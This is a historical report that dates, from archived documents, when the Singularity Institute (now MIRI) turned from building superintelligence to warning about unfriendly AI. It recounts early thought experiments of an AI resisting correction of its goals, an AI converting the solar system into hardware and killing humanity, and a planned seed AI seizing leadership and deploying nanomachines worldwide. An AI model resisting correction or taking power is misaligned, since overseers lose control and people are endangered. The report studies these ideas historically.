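# When the Singularity Institute Turned to the Risk of Unfriendly AI: Dating the Change from Its Public Record, 2000–2008

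## The institute and the dates given for its change

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, set out in 2000 to build an artificial intelligence smarter than any human being. Since 2013 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It now does research and public outreach meant to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, and it argues that the only reasonable course is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the problem of aligning such systems with human values. Published accounts disagree about when the institute's message shifted from building superintelligence towards preventing the harm it could do.

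Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the institute in Atlanta, Georgia, in July 2000, though sources differ on the day. Yudkowsky was twenty and had been writing about the design of a superhuman AI since the late 1990s. Brian Atkins was an Internet entrepreneur who had met Yudkowsky on the Extropians list, a mailing list for people who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blogger's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, describes Sabine Atkins as an Internet entrepreneur too. *Yudkowsky* (2005), an older copy of that article, names only the two men as founders, but MIRI itself names all three.

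For its first years the institute existed mainly online and depended on donations from transhumanists and futurists. It gained tax-exempt status as a public charity in April 2001, and Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians mailing list in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that supporters could now give by check or PayPal. The Foresight Institute (2001), a nanotechnology organisation in Palo Alto, passed the news on to its own readers. A second mailing list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), had opened in February 2000 for discussion of superintelligent AI and related subjects. The institute did not hire its second full-time employee, the executive director Tyler Emerson, until March 2004. A fundraising drive later that year brought in $35,000 over three months. The May 2004 issue of its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Singularity Institute, 2004), includes the donors for March and April,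 a volunteer meeting and a question-and-answer session with Yudkowsky. In February 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors already lived. Its public record from these years consists largely of web pages, mailing-list posts and long online documents, many of them by Yudkowsky alone.

### The Singularity and seed AI

The institute used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, though the word has since picked up many other meanings. *What is the Singularity?* (2010), a blogger's copy of an introductory page that the institute added to its website in 2002, opens with this definition. Vernor Vinge had coined the term by analogy with physics. In his analogy, forecasts break down once the future contains minds smarter than the forecaster's, just as physical models break down at the centre of a black hole. The institute listed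 AI as one of several routes to such intelligence, along with direct links between brains and computers, genetic engineering, and scans of the brain fine enough to run it on a computer.

The institute thought the Singularity mattered because of a feedback loop. Human intelligence produces technology, and if technology can in turn raise intelligence, the resulting smarter minds will be better at producing still smarter ones. They might also be much faster. Most neurons fire at most 200 times a second, while computer chips of the day ran at about two billion cycles a second. The institute inferred that a millionfold speed-up in thinking should be physically possible, so that a year of thought would take 31 seconds. But it treated both speed and repeated self-improvement as secondary. In its view, a single mind well beyond the human range would already count as a Singularity.

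On this definition the Singularity is neither good nor bad. A machine that cured every disease would qualify, as would one that killed everyone. The founders nonetheless spoke of it as something to bring about, and *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave the word a second sense to describe that goal. In this sense, the Singularity was the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future. As late as April 2004, the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) quoted the institute's website describing a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Whether that phrase sounds reckless depends largely on which sense its writer meant.

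The institute's preferred route was seed AI, an AI designed to understand and improve its own design. As Yudkowsky described it in the plan, such a system starts out less intelligent than a human. It redesigns itself to become somewhat more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to find a better redesign, and repeats this until it passes human ability. Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had built out of heuristics, or rules of thumb, was a precedent of sorts. Some of its heuristics rewrote other heuristics, including those that did the rewriting. Many of the rewritten heuristics crashed, and the program discarded them. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length work that the institute published in June 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) called Eurisko in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, though one with no general intelligence.

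*Creating Friendly AI* also uses the term "hard takeoff" for runaway self-improvement that carries an AI from human level or below to far above it within days or hours. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid takeoff was most likely, and expected that the first AI to undergo one would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world.

### Friendly AI, unfriendly AI and existential risk

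If that expectation is right, much depends on the first seed AI's goals. Friendly AI was the institute's term for an AI whose goals are benevolent by design and remain so as it changes itself. Yudkowsky also used the term for the field of study. He meant that people would recognise the AI's behaviour as benevolent, not that it should have human feelings of friendship. The work involved three problems: building an AI that makes a given decision correctly, building one that can learn which decisions are correct, and building one that has the goal of learning this. He considered only the last specific to Friendly AI, since the other two resembled problems that any AI researcher would face.

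*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute's introductory article, uses the example of a car factory to explain why it matters what an AI wants. Suppose an AI has one absolute goal, to paint cars green, and the factory decides that the cars should be red. An AI that can modify itself and foresee the results will resist the correction, because it predicts that the new goal would lead it to paint cars red, which is a worse outcome by the standard of its present goal. The institute proposed giving the AI goals that it holds as probable rather than certain, and that it understands as having come from programmers who may have made a mistake. The AI can then treat a correction as new information about what it should be doing. The institute thought this would take little effort compared with building an AI, but that somebody had to do it deliberately.

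An unfriendly AI is a powerful AI without such goals. In 2001 Yudkowsky, who spelled it "unFriendly", defined it as an AI that nobody had designed on Friendly AI principles, or one whose Friendliness had failed catastrophically. Such an AI need not hate people or want to rule them. In his example, someone asks a very powerful AI to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The AI's goal gives no weight to human lives, and more computing power would improve its chances of success, so it turns the matter of the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

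Yudkowsky recalled that he had probably first heard this story from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In 2001 he told it with some reserve, giving it to an imagined sceptic and replying that everyone in the audience, including the sceptic, already knows such behaviour is unfriendly. If an AI could fully understand that judgement, its designers might not have to compromise at all. A catastrophe described in a document of this period is therefore weak evidence that its author expected one.

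Existential risk is the broadest of the institute's terms. It covers any risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, whatever the cause. Yudkowsky's plan includes the idea under the name "failure", meaning any event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system. A war with billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure. But the technology he feared most in the plan was nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, and he saw AI as the way to get ahead of it. Talk of extinction in the institute's early writing therefore doesn't prove that the institute was worried about AI.

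### Three dates for one change

By 2010, outsiders knew the institute for its concern with the dangers of AI. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post on the charity evaluator's blog, describes the institute's mission as lowering the risks of creating an AI far beyond human abilities. Accounts differ on how long this had been its mission.

The earliest date comes from the institute itself. MIRI's history page gives the founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". It says that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that there would be a problem in aligning such an AI with human values, and that the institute decided in the same period to turn most of its research to that problem. Wikipedia's current article gives much the same founding purpose but dates the focus on risk to 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley. The institute's tax returns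 suggest a still later date. American charities state their primary exempt purpose on a yearly public return, Form 990. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, the institute's stated purpose stayed the same from 2000 to 2006 and first changed in the return for 2007. The dates therefore span as much as seven years, from the institute's founding in 2000 to 2007.

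Some of the disagreement may be only apparent, because the accounts date different things. MIRI's dates refer to Yudkowsky's realisation and the research that followed from it. Timelines gives the same span, 2000 to 2003, for the period in which he came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The 2005 date refers to the institute's activities after it moved, and the 2007 date to a sentence on a government form. The institute could have changed in each of these respects at a different time, so each date could be right for the change it describes.

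Another account has the institute hardly changing at all. According to the Wikipedia text that *Yudkowsky* preserves from November 2005, the founders set up the institute after long discussion of the "great risk and opportunity" of smarter-than-human intelligence, and its goal is to develop a theory of Friendly AI and implement it in software. Whoever wrote that, only five years after the founding, believed risk was among the original motives. The unchanged purpose on the early tax returns supports this account in one respect, since it already contained the word "Friendly".

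The remaining questions are when the institute's public wording changed and whether it changed at once or gradually. MIRI notes that the term "alignment" in this sense is more than a decade younger than the work it now describes, so a search of the early documents has to look for the words the institute used at the time.

Public wording is evidence of what the founders believed, but *The Plan to Singularity* shows two reasons it could differ from their views at the time. First, old text could stay up after plans changed. After July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the institute's creation had made much of the plan obsolete, but he left the old text below it, so a reader who missed the note would have taken abandoned strategy for current policy. Second, the wording could depend on the audience. In the same plan, he asked whether Singularitarians, as the project's supporters called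 themselves, should tone down their message for fear of causing panic. He answered "maybe" for introductory pages and printed material, but saw no point in it for the advanced websites. The pages that most newcomers read may therefore have been the most toned down.

A tax form is also doubtful evidence of what the institute believed in a given year, because whoever fills it in can copy the previous year's sentence without thinking about it. A mailing-list post by Yudkowsky shows what he was prepared to argue that day, but the other founders may not have shared his view. If a new warning on the institute's website was sincere, the change of mind behind it had happened by the time the warning appeared, possibly months or years earlier.

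## Deciding what would count as a turn

A person can want both to accelerate the Singularity and to reduce the risk from unfriendly AI, so finding when the institute stopped promising the first and began promising the second would not reliably date the change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom held both aims. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he warned that a superintelligence with a badly chosen top goal might turn the whole Earth into paperclip factories, and he cited Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for the view that its top goal should be friendliness. Yet he concluded that humanity would run the least overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

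He argues that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk in any case. Advanced nanotechnology, used in war or terrorism, is a separate danger that a superintelligence could help remove. Humanity therefore faces both risks if nanotechnology comes first, but developing superintelligence first may spare it the risk from nanotechnology.

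Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a 30% risk of extinction and nanotechnology a 10% risk, and that a safe superintelligence would eliminate the nanotechnology risk. Building AI first then gives a 70% chance of survival, and letting nanotechnology come first gives 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. But if researchers could use the extra years to cut the risk from AI to 20%, waiting would give 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and would be the better choice. So someone could go from urging haste to urging delay just by changing their mind about how much safety research can achieve in that time, without caring any more about extinction than before.

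Bostrom later modelled this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only the interests of people now alive. He found that under many assumptions the best policy combines haste and caution, developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Yudkowsky had a similar reason for haste before the institute existed. In April 1999 a correspondent asked whether the Singularity was inevitable. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: LIST: Singularitarians*, replied that it wasn't, because runaway nanomachines might consume the planet first, but that without a Singularity someone would eventually "blow up the planet". He saw no other realistic stable outcome, which, if true, would make delay a risk.

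Competition gives another reason to hurry. If careless people are going to build a dangerous AI, building a safe one first is a safety measure. In a February 2011 interview with the institute, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2011), someone who doubted that the institute's work would help still agreed that a friendly AI would be enormously beneficial if it came before an unfriendly one.

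### Five signs

A writer can combine these positions in many ways, so checking each document for five separate signs is more useful than giving it a single verdict. Each sign is either present or absent in a document.

- Safe design: benevolent goals for the AI are part of the stated aim.
- Danger: the authors name AI itself as a major threat.
- Condition: the authors hold that building must wait until someone has worked out how to make the AI safe.
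- Speed: the authors no longer urge haste.
- Mission: the stated purpose is to lower risk, not to build AI.

Danger applies only when the threat comes from AI and not from, say, nanotechnology. Condition requires more than Safe design, because programmers who work on an AI's intelligence and benevolence at the same time have a safe design in mind but aren't waiting for anything.

The speed criterion is the hardest to apply, because a document can meet it simply by not mentioning speed. A notice about a volunteer meeting, for example, wouldn't urge haste in any year. Silence about speed should therefore count only in a document that sets out the institute's aims or the reasons for them, and only if earlier documents of the same kind did urge haste.

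The answers also have to depend on what a passage means rather than which words it uses. Yudkowsky later told visitors to his own website to forget the word "Singularity", which had picked up "unsavory connotations" since the institute's founding. If the word becomes rarer in the institute's writing, that may reflect embarrassment about the word rather than a change of aim.

### A text from each end

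Two texts from outside the period 2000 to 2008 illustrate the ends of the scale. The earlier is the charter of a mailing list for Singularitarians, which Yudkowsky (1999) announced in *LIST: Singularitarians* on 5 April 1999, fifteen months before the institute was founded. He described the members as people interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible" through various "ultratechnologies". He hoped to attract Internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers, and wanted them to discuss specific projects and immediate choices. He mentioned no danger from AI, no need for benevolent goals and no reason to wait, so the charter shows none of the five signs.

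The charter is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's attitude to ethics. He excluded philosophy, ethics and morality from the list, along with the question of whether a future is desirable in principle. But he called such questions "entirely legitimate" and sent them to the Extropians list. He also let members briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal. Some of the charter's silence about safety may therefore be due to the kind of list he wanted.

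The later text is the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). In it the institute called itself the only organisation "dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence", so Danger is a yes. Safe design is also a yes, because the president, Michael Vassar, wrote in the opening letter that machines with "stable, beneficial goals" could bring unprecedented well-being, and the first of the institute's three strategies was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory. The plan sets out the institute's aims at length without urging anyone to hurry, so Speed is a yes.

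The evidence on Mission is less clear. The formal mission was "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", which would suit either a group that meant to build the AI or one that meant only to guard against it. The first priority for 2011 and 2012 was research on "creating a positive singularity". The line about catastrophic risks comes further down, in a description of the institute's current situation, but it still states what the institute was for. A 2010 GiveWell post supports it by describing the mission in terms of lowering risks. The GiveWell writer didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors, and so had little reason to flatter it, but knew the subject only from two blogs and from talking to Vassar. The post's description is probably close to how people at the institute were then presenting their work. In *Singularity Institute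 Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), a discussion of the plan among its readers, one reader described the goal as making sure that a Singularity, if it occurs, doesn't destroy humanity. On balance, Mission is a yes.

The plan contains nothing on Condition, so the answer is no. An example of a yes comes from an essay that Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had held the title of director of research at the institute, published in October 2010 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He used the name "Scary Idea" for a view he found among the institute's leaders and supporters, that anyone who moves towards advanced general AI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race. According to Goertzel, this was why the institute's researchers weren't trying to build an AI at the time. He rejected the idea and complained that he had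 never seen a clear argument for it, though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. As a critic, he may have stated the view a little more starkly than its supporters would have. Still, his account suggests that people close to the institute could know a condition well even when the institute's formal plan left it out.

### Dating a sign by a bracket

Documents rarely survive from every day, so they seldom show exactly when a sign of a turn first appeared. Cancer researchers have the same difficulty with tumours that return between two scans. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* (Zabor, Pennell and Patil, 2026) advises researchers to record both the last clear scan and the first positive one, because the tumour returned at an unknown date between them.

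The same method works for wording. In a hypothetical example, a phrase is absent from a web page on 1 March and present on 1 November, so it was added at some point in those eight months. Dating the change to 1 November could be wrong by almost eight months, and nothing may have happened at the midpoint, about 1 July. A copy of the page from 1 June would narrow the range to five months if it lacked the phrase and to three if it contained it.

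Zabor and colleagues also warn against treating the last day a patient was known to be alive as a day the patient was known to be free of cancer, since only a scan could show that. Similarly, a fundraising notice that doesn't mention danger is evidence that the institute was active, but not that its message lacked a warning. Only a document in which a reader would expect to find the sign can set the early end of a bracket. Because old pages can stay online unchanged, the early end is the last such document that lacks the sign and predates the first document with it.

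The earliest and latest dates need care too. In the 1999 charter Yudkowsky gave the list's launch as Sunday 11 March, but 11 March was a Thursday that year, and his covering message has 11 April, which was a Sunday. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2011) announced its strategic plan on a page dated 26 August 2011, but the page uses a name that the institute adopted only in 2013, so someone must have edited it later.

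Once each sign has a bracket, we can ask whether the turn was abrupt. If one bracket starts after another ends, the signs cannot all have appeared together, and the shortest time the whole change can have taken is the gap between the earliest end and the latest start. The longest it can have taken is the time from the earliest start to the latest end.

In another constructed example, Safe design appears between 1 March and 1 November of one year, and Condition appears between 1 May and 1 August two years later. The two changes are then between eighteen and twenty-nine months apart, which would make the turn gradual. An abrupt turn would leave five short brackets that all overlap, as if the institute had rewritten its message within a few weeks or months. Long brackets that overlap can't show whether the turn was gradual or abrupt. If all five cover the same three years, the institute may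 have made every change at once or spread them over the whole period.

### Where careful readers could disagree

Readers of the institute's website once disagreed in this way. Giles (2011), in *[Altruist Support] Fix the SIAI's website* objected to a page that gave the institute's mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". Giles, a prospective supporter, found this "gung-ho" and out of keeping with the rest of the site. One commenter answered that "Singularity" here meant a good Singularity, as it often had in earlier years. Someone replied that the next part of the page was about the hope of saving millions of lives by reaching this future a few years earlier. That supports Giles's reading, so the answer on Speed is no. Even if the commenter was right about the word, assuming a good outcome is different from planning to design one, so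 the sentence doesn't satisfy Safe design either. The institute had already told Giles that the page was out of date.

Four constructed sentences, none of them from the institute, show where the signs are hardest to apply.

A search for mentions of extinction would find the sentence "Humanity may not survive the century, and a superhuman AI is its best protection," but the AI in it is the remedy. The sentence is therefore marked "no" for danger, and careful readers should agree with that marking.

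The sentence "We mean to build a benevolent AI as soon as possible, before somebody careless builds one" is plainly a yes on Safe design and a no on Speed. Danger is less clear, but there is a stronger case for a no, because the definition requires the authors to name a threat and the writer hasn't named one. A reader could still argue that the hurry makes sense only if a careless AI would be a major threat.

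"The institute exists to see that the arrival of superhuman AI goes well" is close to the formal mission of 2011 and raises the same doubt about Mission. A workable rule is to answer no unless the same document also states that the purpose is to prevent some harm. The 2011 plan passes because of its line about catastrophic risks.

The sentence "Nobody should switch on a self-improving AI until its designers have shown that its goals are safe" could reasonably be answered either way on Condition. A strict reader would answer no, because the programmers may write the whole system before showing that its goals are safe, as long as they don't run it. A generous reader could answer yes, because a seed AI is supposed to do much of its own building once it runs, so switching it on is part of building it.

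Zabor and colleagues recommend settling the rules for ambiguous cases before opening the records, then repeating the analysis with other reasonable definitions. For the institute's documents, that means scoring each doubtful passage both strictly and generously, and giving two brackets if the results differ. Suppose the institute had published the sentence about switching on an AI two years before it first told programmers not to start building. Generous scoring would then date Condition two years earlier than strict scoring.

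## Finding the documents and checking their dates

To find the earliest and latest dates for the change, we have to know when each text was public. The date at the top of an early document often isn't enough to show this, because many of the institute's early texts survive only as copies, and people have since edited some of them.

### What each kind of date proves

The natural place to start is the Wayback Machine's copies of the institute's first website, singinst.org. The earliest is from 14 September 2000, according to Timelines. A capture shows that a page existed by that date, but its text could be from any time before. The site was probably up before the first capture. Atkins signed a message to the Extropians list as the institute's director, with the singinst.org address underneath. In the list's archive, that message is numbered before one that J. R. Molloy (2000) sent on 3 September,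 *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*. A capture can also come years after a document was written. The Wayback Machine saved one PDF of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* on 19 November 2018, more than seventeen years after the date on its title page.

Posts to the Extropians list and SL4 have the firmest dates, because the mail software stamped each message with a time. The stamp shows the day on which the author made a statement in public, though the date can differ by a day between archives because they use different time zones. Molloy's message was sent late on 3 September in US Mountain Time, when it was already 4 September in London.

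Announcements on other organisations' websites are useful because the institute couldn't revise them later, but they can be hard to date. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* has no date, only a reminder about a gathering "this weekend". However, the Foresight Institute archives it under April 2001, and Yudkowsky told the Extropians list the same news on 8 April. Neighbouring items can also help, as with a Foresight Institute notice that "Friendly AI" was open for commentary. It appears beside a story about a British ban on human cloning that mentions Thursday 19 April 2001. That fits the version history of *Creating Friendly AI*, which lists a draft as beginning to circulate on 18 April.

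A newsletter is reliably dated but may reprint older text. Emerson (2004), the institute's new executive director, sent its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, to SL4 on 18 May 2004. The featured article was an extract from *What is the Singularity?*, which had been on the institute's website since October 2002. Another item came from the institute's list of frequently asked questions, which went up on the same day as that page, so the passage could have been nineteen months old. The update on the AI project, however, contains the phrase "As of May 2004", so somebody wrote or revised it for the issue. The bulletin proves that the institute was still willing to circulate the older passages in May 2004, but not that anyone there would have written the same thing then.

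A tax return covers a whole year and does not show when the institute wrote the sentence about its purpose. It proves only that the institute gave the government this description for that year.

The last kind of source is a dated quotation by an outsider. The blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) quoted part of the institute's introductory text on 26 April 2004, so those words were public by then. But because bloggers choose what to quote, a page may have contained a warning about AI even if the extract does not.

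### Early texts with later changes

In the surviving mirror of SL4, every institute address in the May 2004 bulletin is at intelligence.org, including Emerson's e-mail and the volunteers' chat server. According to Timelines, the institute's website at that address began to work only in February 2013. A reader might therefore suspect that someone wrote or rewrote the bulletin nine years after its date.

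Two copies of a different message suggest a more innocent explanation. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded a press release to SL4 on 13 April 2006, and the mirror's copy again gives the institute's website as intelligence.org. Yudkowsky sent the same release to the extropy-chat list at the same second, and that copy has singinst.org. Both copies give Emerson's e-mail address as "emerson at singinst dot org". Someone probably used software to replace every "singinst.org" in the SL4 archive, but missed Emerson's address because it was written in words. The footer on the mirror's pages shows that they were regenerated on 17 July 2013, five months after the new website opened. The surviving Extropians archive, whose pages date from November 2002, still has the old address.

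Apart from the addresses, the press release is the same in both copies, including the paragraph on the institute's aims. One matching pair doesn't prove that the whole archive is reliable, but it gives no reason to think that anyone changed anything else.

Archives can also lose text. In an archived copy of Yudkowsky's 1999 post announcing the Singularitarians list, there is nothing between the quotation marks where the list's name should be, and the subscription address is missing.

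The 2018 capture of *Creating Friendly AI* contains more extensive changes. The title page keeps the date of 15 June 2001 but has the institute's later name, Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also gives San Francisco as the place of publication, although the institute was in Georgia until 2005. The reference list includes a web page accessed on 24 November 2012 and a 2002 article by Bostrom, and some of the links lead to captures from July 2011. An editor could have made all these changes without altering a word of the argument, but the reprint alone can't prove that a particular sentence was there in 2001.

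According to the version history at the back, Yudkowsky put the first draft online on 16 January 2001, as part of an older document called *Coding a Transhuman AI*, but didn't link it to the institute's website until April. Until then it had the older document's copyright line, with the year 2000 and his own name. Anyone who found a copy of the February draft would probably date it to 2000 and so credit the institute with a long treatment of Friendly AI in its first six months. In fact, the work was still unfinished in February 2001, and the institute's website had no link to it.

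Editors have sometimes updated the institute's name within a sentence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, has MIRI's name on its title page, but its abstract describes what "the Singularity Institute" aims to do. In MIRI's web version, the matching sentence uses the new name. A later name in a statement of aims is therefore weak evidence that the statement itself is late.

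The most misleading case is an entry in an online bibliography, which dates the Singularity Institute's *About SIAI* to 2000. The entry's abstract, labelled as AI-generated, describes the institute as devoted to research on beneficial AI, the Singularity and existential risks from anticipated technologies. If the date were right, the institute would have made existential risk one of its main subjects in the year it was founded.

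The entry's date of 2000 is almost certainly wrong. The press release of April 2006 lists the institute's three research fields as beneficial AI, the Singularity, and "global catastrophic risks associated with anticipated technologies". The abstract lists the same three subjects in the same order and includes the odd phrase "anticipated technologies". It also mentions the institute's conferences, and the institute's own conference series, the Singularity Summit, began in 2006. The abstract gives 2000 as the institute's founding year, which whoever compiled the entry may have mistaken for the year of publication. The page the abstract summarises probably dates from about 2006 or later. Because a machine wrote the abstract, its exact wording isn't evidence of the institute's wording in any year.

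### The founding day

Sources give two dates for the institute's founding, 22 July and 27 July 2000. *Yudkowsky*, the copy of the Wikipedia article from November 2005, gives 22 July. The institute's own About page, as quoted in Timelines, gives 27 July as the date of incorporation. The return for 2000 gives only "July 2000". By April 2011 the Wikipedia text in *Singularity Institute* gave only the year, and Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* wrongly gives 2001.

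For the legal act of incorporation, 27 July is the better date. It comes from the institute, and it was a Thursday, while 22 July was a Saturday, when a state office was unlikely to register a corporation. Both dates could be right if the founders agreed to set up the institute that weekend and completed the paperwork the following week, but that is a guess. The About page isn't a record from the time either. It describes the institute as tax-exempt, so somebody wrote or revised that version after April 2001. The articles of incorporation would settle the matter, though a difference of five days doesn't affect the dating of the institute's turn to the risk of unfriendly AI.

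### How far to trust the Timelines chronology

The Timelines chronology, first written by Issa Rice, is this report's only source for the first capture of singinst.org, the About page and the wording of the tax returns. The 2018 copy of *Creating Friendly AI* is the only Wayback capture consulted directly, and all other information about captures and returns is second-hand.

The chronology does well on dates that can be checked against other sources. It dates the release of *The Plan to Singularity* to 1 January 2000, the news of tax-exempt status to 8 April 2001 and a major upgrade of the website to 1 October 2002. Yudkowsky's posts to the Extropians list confirm all three. When sources conflict, it sometimes shows the conflict. The bulletin dates the institute's announcement of Emerson's appointment to 4 March 2004, the 2005 Wikipedia text dates his hiring to 11 March, and Timelines gives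 "March 4–11".

It has at least one factual error, repeating Yudkowsky's own mistaken date of 11 March 1999 for the launch of the Singularitarians list. So it is a better guide to what a document contained than to whether the document was right. It also has typing errors, such as a note that dates a blog post to 1009, and a phrase copied from a tax return could contain one too.

The chronology cites only the 2000 return and the About page to support its claim that the stated purpose stayed the same until 2007. It cites the 2007 return for the change that year. It doesn't cite any of the returns in between, though Rice or another contributor may well have looked at them.

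The chronology calls the institute "MIRI" in every year, so only the passages in quotation marks are evidence of the institute's wording. Its coverage is also uneven. A note from July 2017 lists one event each for 2003 and 2007 and three for 2008. Contributors have added more since, but the lack of a recorded change of message in those years is only weak evidence that none occurred.

### Old pages and different readers

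An organisation's website can lag behind its policy. On 1 October 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) announced in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* that two new pages had replaced "An Introduction to the Singularity", which he called "now-outdated" and said was offline. In May 2001 he had still been sending people on the Extropians list to the site's introduction, which was probably the same page. If so, it stayed up for more than fifteen months after the institute published *Creating Friendly AI*. A capture of the page from the summer of 2002 would show what the institute was still displaying, but it would be poor evidence of what the institute would have chosen to write then.

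The opposite can happen when an author revises a page and leaves the original date at the top. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) has 1 January 2000 in the heading and, a little further down, a revision date of 19 April 2001, one day after the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* opened for comment. A remark about safe AI in the surviving copy could therefore belong to either date, and we would need an earlier copy to tell which.

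Texts from the same month can differ because they had different readers. In April 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list only that the institute could accept tax-deductible donations. Many of those readers had followed his plans for years. The version on the Foresight Institute's website, whose readers were mainly interested in nanotechnology, adds a paragraph on the institute's research and long-term purpose. The draft on Friendly AI, which runs to 278 pages in the later reprint, appeared ten days after the mailing-list post. The three texts would score differently on the five signs, but the institute's aims are unlikely to have changed in ten days.

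Fundraising texts also emphasize what the money will pay for. In the May 2004 bulletin, the FAQ extract explains how to accelerate the Singularity, while the appeal for donations is about paying for work on safety. In the appeal, the institute had to persuade readers that one researcher's salary mattered. The FAQ extract answers a general question about why the institute had chosen AI, and may have been left over from 2002. To find a change over time, it's safer to compare appeals with earlier appeals and introductions with earlier introductions.

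### A checking procedure

Four checks catch most of these errors. *The Plan to Singularity* shows what each can and can't establish.

1. **Find the earliest copy.** The surviving copy of the plan that Yudkowsky wrote was last modified on 25 April 2001, almost sixteen months after he released it. Without an older copy, that is the latest date by which its exact wording existed.
2. **Compare a second copy, or anything from the time that describes the text.** Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, announced the plan on 1 January 2000 and gave 2010 as the target date. The surviving copy has the same target, so that part of the plan goes back to the beginning. The announcement can't confirm sentences that it doesn't mention.
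3. **Look for later notes.** Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete on 1 September 2000, according to Timelines, because of the institute's creation and a change in his AI strategy. From then on, the plan's presence online doesn't show that he still endorsed it.
4. **Record the audience.** Yudkowsky posted the plan to the Singularitarians, Extropians and transhuman mailing lists, whose members were mostly sympathetic to the idea. A later page for newcomers is therefore a poor comparison.

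## January to September 2000: the founding aim in the founders' words

The fullest statement of the Singularity Institute's purpose is *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky released on 1 January 2000. In it he proposed that somebody set up such an organisation, and seven months later he and two others did. He described the plan as an attempt to change the future, not to forecast it, and said he meant to spend his life carrying it out.

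The surviving copy of the plan is from April 2001, but what it omits was probably missing from the original too. By then Yudkowsky was circulating a long draft on Friendly AI, so if he had revised the plan's aims, he would more likely have added a concern about the AI's goals than deleted one. His announcement of 1 January also includes the plan's original table of contents, with the size of each section. The longest section is "If nanotech comes first", at 28 kilobytes, and no heading mentions the safety of the AI.

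### Building the AI

Yudkowsky reduced the task to two requirements: create an AI in order to win, and do it before nanotechnology in order not to lose. He thought no private team could work fast enough alone, so the core software would be open source. Companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and their money and programmers would advance the technology. The work would begin with a new programming language, Flare, and a general framework for AI programs, Aicore, and end with a seed AI called Elisson. He allowed about four years to attract a substantial number of users and six more to finish, which would just meet his target of 2010.

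If Elisson looked promising, the institute would quietly spend a couple of million dollars to rent a supercomputer for a few days and run Elisson on it. Once the AI had passed human ability, it would take over leadership of the project and develop nanotechnology, probably within days. Tiny machines would then spread across the world, disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots, and the 150,000 daily deaths would stop.

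Yudkowsky gave Elisson the goal of thinking better, by which he meant representing, predicting and manipulating reality better. In the plan's opening statement of purpose, the AI improves itself until "it can decide what to do next". He plainly expected it to decide well, and elsewhere he wrote of creating a mind "unmarred by hate", though that phrase comes from advice on how to move an audience. In his account of the final run, he counts on the AI's benevolence without describing how anyone would build it in.

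The institute's role was mainly to fund the work. Yudkowsky's best guess was that two programmers could start with about $100,000 if $300,000 was available to keep them going for three years. He expected the money to come from foundations and wealthy individuals. He ruled out venture capital, partly because starting a company would take too long and partly because few investors would accept the project's purpose, "the end of the human condition".

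### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky thought all this had to happen quickly because he expected powerful organisations to develop the military uses of nanotechnology as fast as they could, try to keep everyone else from getting it, and then use it for blackmail or attack. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that had helped to prevent a nuclear war, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He admitted that he found the exact course of events hard to picture, but he predicted that such weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened.

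To see which technologies could arrive in time, he estimated when each would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by about 2010, or earlier. He expected AI in 2020 and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, in 2040. On these estimates AI would arrive about ten years too late, but he thought it was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up. He saw almost no chance of bringing uploading forward by thirty years.

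Yudkowsky wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, so if nanotechnology had come to look more distant, he could have slowed down without changing any of his other opinions. A later document that no longer urges haste may therefore reflect a changed forecast about nanotechnology rather than a new worry about AI.

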